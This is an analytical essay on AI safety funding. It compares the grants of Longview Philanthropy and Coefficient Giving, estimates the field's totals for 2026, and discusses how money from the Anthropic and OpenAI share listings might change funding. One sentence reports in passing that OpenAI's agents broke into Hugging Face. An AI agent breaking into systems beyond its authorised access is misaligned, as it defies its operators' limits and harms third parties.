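Longview's public lists mark some ECF projects as jointly funded with "partners", a word that may cover the donors Longview advises as well as independent funders. Longview reports that its nuclear fund often shares grants "to prevent duplication". The consortium's awards support the claim that the fund often shares grants, but they don't show what each funder would have paid alone, so an outsider can't tell whether the arrangement prevented any duplication.

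Coordination also has drawbacks. If funders read each other's assessments before deciding, they may repeat each other's mistakes, and a rejected group has fewer independent chances at funding. SFF's separation from Longview may therefore be useful, even if it causes some duplicated work.

### Small donors and first-time applicants

Someone with $500 to give in December 2026 has fewer vetted choices than a year earlier. Longview directed ECF donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, though it had not evaluated that fund in depth. The Risks and Resilience Fund had relied on the ECF for half of its grantmaking. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation. If the result is favourable, some of the money donated from October onwards will probably go to the nuclear fund. Giving What We Can will hold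 the rest until it finishes more evaluations in early 2027.

Donors who don't want to wait can use Giving What We Can's website to choose the nuclear fund, the Transformative AI Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Giving What We Can lists all three as promising but had not finished evaluating any of them when it announced its plans. In 2023 it hoped to assess the Founders Pledge fund in 2024. That fund is the only one of the three broad enough to replace the ECF for donors who also care about pandemics.

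People looking for a first grant still have several places to apply. SFF considers new groups, but an individual researcher needs a charity to receive the money, and a full round takes six to eight months. Its smaller "speculation grants" usually arrive within a month of approval. Lightcone Commons can fund individuals and companies directly. It expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and plans a new round about every three months. The nuclear consortium also accepts open applications, but rejected nearly all of them in its first round.

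The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement for the LTFF because anyone can apply at any time without knowing a grantmaker. It started with about $1 million, enough for six grants at the top of its usual range or roughly 25 of the LTFF's average size.

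## Has Longview made AI safety less dependent on Open Philanthropy?

Longview has brought new donors into AI safety, but Coefficient Giving has also greatly increased its giving, so the field may depend on Coefficient almost as heavily as before. The answer depends largely on Longview's total for 2026, which is uncertain.

### The case for more funders

An organisation with one large funder can lose most of its budget through a single refusal. The funder may think the work is poor, but it may also have changed strategy or have nobody free to read the renewal request. FTX's collapse was an extreme case, because the money vanished for reasons unrelated to the grantees. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that the movement had learned to avoid relying on a single donor (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a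 charitable windfall*).

Open Philanthropy itself made much of the case for more AI safety funders, a few weeks before it was renamed Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that funding is concentrated in Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and that they have very likely missed good opportunities. For example, Open Philanthropy was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a small multi-donor fund, had already been paying for some of this research.

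Good Ventures also turns down some grants that Open Philanthropy's staff consider outstanding. Some conservative groups working on AI policy, for instance, may not suit it. A policy group's donors also affect how much influence it has and with whom. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones, so Good Ventures can't meet these needs by giving more money.

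Many of the top grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their income. Suppose a group will take no more than half its money from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million from other donors. It can then accept up to $1 million from Good Ventures. If a Longview client gives it another $200,000, it can accept another $200,000 from Good Ventures. The client's gift then raises the group's income by $400,000, provided Good Ventures wants to give more.

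For these reasons, and because it considered the whole field short of money, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next dollar Good Ventures would spend on AI safety. It published no calculation, and it was seeking donors who could give at least $250,000 a year. Still, an adviser has little reason to understate the value of its main funder's grants, which makes the claim somewhat more credible.

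Some people at Coefficient think that people who can assess grants are scarcer than money. In May 2026 the leader of one of its AI teams argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog 2026) that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes recommended grants for SFF, was puzzled about why Coefficient couldn't find good, underfunded groups in a month or two when SFF's temporary recommenders seemed able to.

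lukeprog replied that a good group may still be short of money because it is waiting in Coefficient's queue, its extra work falls below Coefficient's bar, or it is trying to diversify and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". A second funder with its own staff helps with the queue even if it judges grants exactly as Coefficient does.

The same exchange contains an argument against having many funders. In some cases lukeprog had private information that made an SFF grantee look less promising, and wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have chosen it. When many funders decide separately, the most optimistic one can pay for a project that the others rejected for good reasons. This matters most if the project could do harm and the other funders keep their reasons private. But experienced funders also make mistakes. Another commenter thought Coefficient's grant to OpenAI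 looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

### How far has the balance shifted?

Public estimates from mid-2026 put Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and Longview's total at $60 million, a ratio of 6.7 to 1. For 2026 the estimates are $1 billion and $350 million, or 2.9 to 1. On these estimates, Longview would become a major funder within a year, but the gap between the two would widen from $340 million to $650 million.

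The $350 million estimate could easily be wrong. It comes from a running total on Longview's website, which rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase for a full year gives $354 million, which assumes that the second half of the year would match the first. But Longview has clients who make eight- and nine-figure gifts, so one or two of them could account for much of the increase.

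The starting point also looks wrong. In mid-2025, Longview's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* already put the total since Longview's founding at more than $120 million. Its *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, gives about $100 million for 2018 to 2024 and more than $70 million for 2025, or about $170 million by the end of 2025. That is nearly twice the website's figure, which may have been out of date or covered only some of the money.

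If the $266 million covers everything since 2018, Longview moved about $96 million in the first half of 2026, or $192 million a year at that rate. That is close to the target of about $200 million in the same advertisement. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes $200 million the safer estimate. With Longview's own figures for both years, the ratio between the two funders falls only slightly, from 5.7 to 1 in 2025 to 5 to 1 in 2026. Longview does not appear to have published a later total.

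Other funders have been growing too. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, began funding work on AI risks in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, planned to give about three times as much as in 2025. The table shows 2026 twice, once with the $350 million estimate for Longview and once with Longview's own target. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

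| Funder | 2025 | 2026, higher estimate | 2026, Longview's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Longview | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Smaller funders | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **554** | **1,780** | **1,630** |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% | 61% |
| Longview's share | 11% | 20% | 12% |

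Coefficient's share falls in both versions, but in the second the OpenAI Foundation accounts for the fall and Longview's share barely changes. Without that foundation, all the other funders together would give a little under 40% as much as Coefficient in both years, far too little to replace Coefficient if it withdrew.

All these totals are rough. Coefficient's figure for 2025 leaves out grants it has not published. lukeprog applied the $1 billion for 2026 to AI grants from Good Ventures alone, but a Coefficient Giving job advertisement gives the same figure for AI and biosecurity together. Longview's totals include nuclear work, and its *Head of Development Operations* describes the $60 million as covering "AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction". Longview's AI spending must therefore be lower, but it has not published the split.

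Some money may also appear in the table twice. Tallinn and Moskovitz both contribute to Lightcone Commons, which is among the smaller funders listed, and Coefficient and Longview could both count the same gift if they both advised the donor. The table leaves out Founders Pledge, whose Global Catastrophic Risks Fund directed only a little over $1 million to frontier AI projects in the first half of 2026, according to its report *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*.

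### What did the operating grants buy?

Open Philanthropy's known grants for Longview's operating costs total about $20 million since December 2023. Longview moved roughly $100 million in 2024 and 2025 combined, about five dollars for every dollar of that support. If it reaches its target for 2026, the ratio would rise to 15 to 1.

Neither ratio measures what the grants caused. Other donors also helped pay Longview's staff. Some of its clients would have given to AI safety anyway, perhaps with help from Open Philanthropy's partnerships team, which by October 2025 was advising more than 20 individual donors in the field. Other funders might have paid for some of the same projects.

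If $70 million of the $100 million would have reached similar work without Longview, then Longview added $30 million. Open Philanthropy could have given its $20 million in operating grants directly to AI safety groups instead, so the net gain would be $10 million. The grants would break even if Longview had caused a fifth of the giving. This calculation ignores the other donors who paid for Longview's staff and assumes that all the projects were equally good.

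Even if the operating grants had only broken even, they would have made AI safety groups slightly less dependent on Good Ventures, because $20 million of the groups' income would have come from other donors. But Longview would still have relied on Good Ventures to pay some of the staff who found those donors.

### Do more donors bring more independent judgement?

In an appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving said that Longview advises donors "independently of Open Philanthropy" and offered to connect them with Longview's pooled funds. Longview's staff do make their own recommendations, but Open Philanthropy had recommended more than $15 million for Longview's operating costs a year earlier. A donor who approaches Coefficient to bring a fresh perspective to the field may therefore end up paying for the choices of an organisation that Coefficient helps to finance.

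The pool of advisers is also very small. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, March 2026) estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Longview started 2026 with six AI grantmakers, between a tenth and a fifth of that total. They come from the same network as the people they fund. *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) introduced Longview's two AI grantmakers, one of whom had previously worked at Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy supported.

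Grantmakers in a small profession can still disagree, and a second team may notice a project that the first had no time to review. But Longview and Coefficient share a basic outlook, including the belief that philanthropy can reduce catastrophic risks from AI. If both overrate a line of research, more donors won't correct the mistake while the same few dozen people advise them. The best evidence of independence would be a list of projects that one funder supported after the other had rejected them on the merits, but neither appears to have published one.

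### Does Longview fund what Coefficient won't?

Longview Philanthropy argues that its teams support work that other funders "can't or won't adequately cover" because they lack the staff or expertise, or because the risk is too great. In its review of 2025, Longview named US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority. It also said it had helped start two fields, digital sentience and hardware-enabled mechanisms. These mechanisms are features of AI chips that could help verify or restrict how people use the chips.

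The claim is most convincing for US policy, where Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Good Ventures was not the right donor for some groups. In June 2026, Longview called US AI policy a main priority and wanted its new grantmakers to build relationships across the political spectrum. But the Frontier AI Fund does not name its grantees publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether it has supported any groups that Good Ventures turned down.

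The case that Longview has made AI safety less dependent on Open Philanthropy is weakest for hardware. Longview may well have enlarged the field with its own call for hardware proposals in 2025, but Open Philanthropy had already supported two think tanks, the Center for New American Security and RAND, to study AI security, including controls built into chips.

Digital sentience is harder to judge. Macroscopic, like Longview, funds work on the welfare of AI systems. A commenter on Longview's review endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but, with low confidence, did not endorse the Digital Sentience Fund. The commenter feared that it would pay for general research into whether AI systems are conscious, and thought it better to start from the long-run future one wants and work out what would bring it about. The fund's manager shared that goal but thought that broader research and building up the field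 were among the best ways to reach it.

The exchange is modest evidence that Longview makes some of its own choices, since it was willing to back work that a supporter of its main AI fund doubted. It does not establish that Coefficient would have refused the same grants.

### New money from AI companies

AI companies and their staff may soon change the balance of AI safety funding far more than Longview has. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in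 October, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

These three sums total $317 billion. If the donors spent 1% of that on AI safety in a year, it would be about $3.2 billion, roughly three times what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

However, most of the money may go elsewhere. Anthropic plans to keep much of its AI safety research in-house and has suggested that the fund might address AI's effects on jobs. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund is unlikely to help much with the US policy advocacy that Longview considers underfunded. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The $250 million in the table is an estimate for its "AI resilience" programme, which also covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

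Anthropic's 5,300 employees are a more natural source of independent donations. About half take part in the company's donation matching, and the company matched some early employees' donations three to one. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money could have affected the 2026 totals.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that outside scrutiny of AI companies could come to depend on those companies' share prices. Stan's example is Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A $36 million grant from Coefficient funds Redwood. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds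 if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

Coefficient's main donors are also linked to Anthropic shares. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. If Anthropic's share price halved, the founders' pledge would fall to $56 billion, the planned fund would fall to $37.5 billion, and the nonprofit's stake would lose half its value. AI safety would have many more donors, but one fall in the market could hurt many of them at once.

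Donors with AI shares can also have mixed motives, because a rule that made AI safer by slowing its development might lower the value of their shares, including those they intended to give away. But AI shares will probably be worth most when the technology is advancing fastest, which may be when safety work most needs money.

*Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) compares the expected windfall with the fortune that Bankman-Fried promised and lost. The resemblance is limited because Anthropic's shares trade publicly and donors can sell them once their restrictions end. If a donor sells in spring 2027 and sets the cash aside for grants, that money no longer depends on the share price. Until donors do this, grantees would be unwise to rely on a pledge when hiring staff.

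Some new money comes from outside the AI industry. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year initiative by ten American foundations. The commitment averages $100 million a year, but the foundations' interests include the arts, education and jobs, so only part of the funding overlaps with Longview's work.

### How much of it could Longview accept?

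Longview's independence policy bars it from accepting most of the largest potential donations, including those from Anthropic's founders and the company's fund. The policy presumably also bars donations from the OpenAI Foundation, although it is worded to cover foundations that a company controls, and the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. These donors could still use Longview's grant recommendations or published research.

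Ordinary employees remain eligible, and Longview had begun to court people like them before the listing. Its service for donors who give at least $100,000 a year suits someone who already worries about AI and has suddenly become rich. In February 2025, Longview held an event for employees of a technology company it did not name, and thought the event went very well.

If 500 Anthropic employees, fewer than one in ten, each gave $400,000 a year through Longview, they would supply $200 million, its entire target for 2026. Longview would then depend less on its existing clients but heavily on one company's staff, while recommending grants to groups that test that company's models or campaign to regulate it. The policy does not limit how much of Longview's money may come from employees of a single AI company.

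Anthropic matches its employees' share donations with shares of its own, which raises a more immediate problem. If both went directly to the Frontier AI Fund, the employee's shares would be allowed, but the company's shares would look like a donation from a frontier AI developer. It is less clear whether the matching shares would count as a company donation if they first went into the employee's donor-advised fund. If Longview refuses matched money, an employee who wants the full match has a reason to choose a different fund.
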